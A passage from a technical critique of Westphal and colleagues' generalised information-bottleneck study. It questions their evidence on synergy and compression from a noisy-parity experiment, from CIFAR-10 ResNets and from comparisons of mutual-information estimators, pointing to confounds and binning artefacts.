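The same problem affects their synthetic experiment. They generated up to ten fair input bits and added noise in a third of cases by setting one randomly chosen bit to 1. They then compared the first bit, the XOR of the first two bits and the parity of all the bits. As they predicted, the more synergistic functions carried less information about both the noise and the clean input. But with ten bits, the noise changes the first bit in 1 case in 60, the two-bit XOR in 1 in 30 and the full parity in 1 in 6, so the parity carries less information about the clean input partly because the noise corrupts it more often.

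They also tested real networks by training ResNets, a common type of image network, with 20 to 110 layers on randomly cropped and flipped CIFAR-10 images. For each ResNet, they trained a student network to predict its outputs from the original images. They measured the synergy between image and cropping or flipping as the student's remaining error divided by the entropy of the outputs. Networks with more synergy had a smaller gap between training and test performance, with a correlation of −0.79.

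This evidence is more relevant, but it has another possible explanation. Even a student that reproduced the first network's probabilities exactly would have some error left if those probabilities were uncertain. A less confident network can therefore seem more synergistic. Networks that overfit tend to be very confident on their training images, which could produce the same correlation even if synergy played no role. Comparing networks with equal confidence on the training images would help separate the two explanations.

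#### Compression under different estimators

Westphal and colleagues then tracked the two terms of the objective during training, using "compression" to mean a fall in the complexity term. With binned estimates, the ordinary IB showed compression only for tanh, as in the earlier dispute. The generalised version showed it for all five activation functions they tried: tanh, ReLU, leaky ReLU, softplus and swish. It also showed compression in networks that learned simple mathematical functions and in ResNets of four depths.

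These results don't settle the original dispute over whether a hidden layer loses information about the input, because the new complexity term involves only the inputs, outputs and labels.

Compression in this sense also does not indicate an XOR-like computation. The generalised bottleneck showed compression for two of the simple functions, the sum and the product of two numbers. Whether a product is negative depends on the signs of the two numbers in the same way as XOR, while a sum needs only a linear readout.

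The results also depend on the estimator. Besides binning, Westphal and colleagues tried the Gaussian copula and kernel density estimation, which smooths the data instead of sorting it into bins.

| Experiment | Binning | Kernel density | Gaussian copula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five activation functions | generalised IB compresses in all, ordinary IB only with tanh | generalised IB compresses in all, ordinary IB in none | both often compress, generalised IB often reverses later |
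| Simple functions | generalised IB compresses in all | generalised IB compresses in all, sometimes reversing | hard to interpret |
| ResNets | generalised IB compresses at all depths | neither interpretable | neither interpretable |

They defend binning by saying that they need estimates throughout training and care more about trends than exact values. They also argue that agreement among the three estimators strongly supports their theory. That is reasonable for the activation functions with binning and kernel density, but not for the ResNets, where the pattern appears with only one estimator. The Gaussian copula is also a poor check on synergy because it cannot detect a pure XOR.

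Binning has a further problem for the ResNets. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so Westphal and colleagues first reduced each image to 50 components. They used 5,000 images and 30 bins. If the estimate counts joint patterns of bins, almost every image will have a unique pattern, even with one component left out, so every set of 49 components will seem to determine Q completely.

Suppose we apply the same procedure to 50 fair input bits and the XOR of two of them. With 5,000 samples, if we leave out any one bit, the other 49 form a different pattern in each sample, so they seem to determine the answer even when the missing bit is one of the two relevant ones. The estimated interaction information is about 1 − 1 − 0 = 0 for every input, and the score is about 0 instead of 0.04. With such estimates, the score can never be positive. Any fall in the complexity term must come from lower entropy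 in Q or less information in single components, and neither shows that the network has begun to combine its inputs.

The plots don't show how large the changes are either, because Westphal and colleagues rescaled both terms to run from 0 to 1. A fall of a thousandth of a bit can look the same as a fall of a whole bit. The ResNet results were erratic with 25 components and showed clearer compression with 100. Westphal and colleagues interpret this as evidence that synergy needs enough dimensions to become visible. But going from 25 to 100 components also makes unique patterns more common and dilutes the score for a single XOR pair from 0.08 to 0.02.
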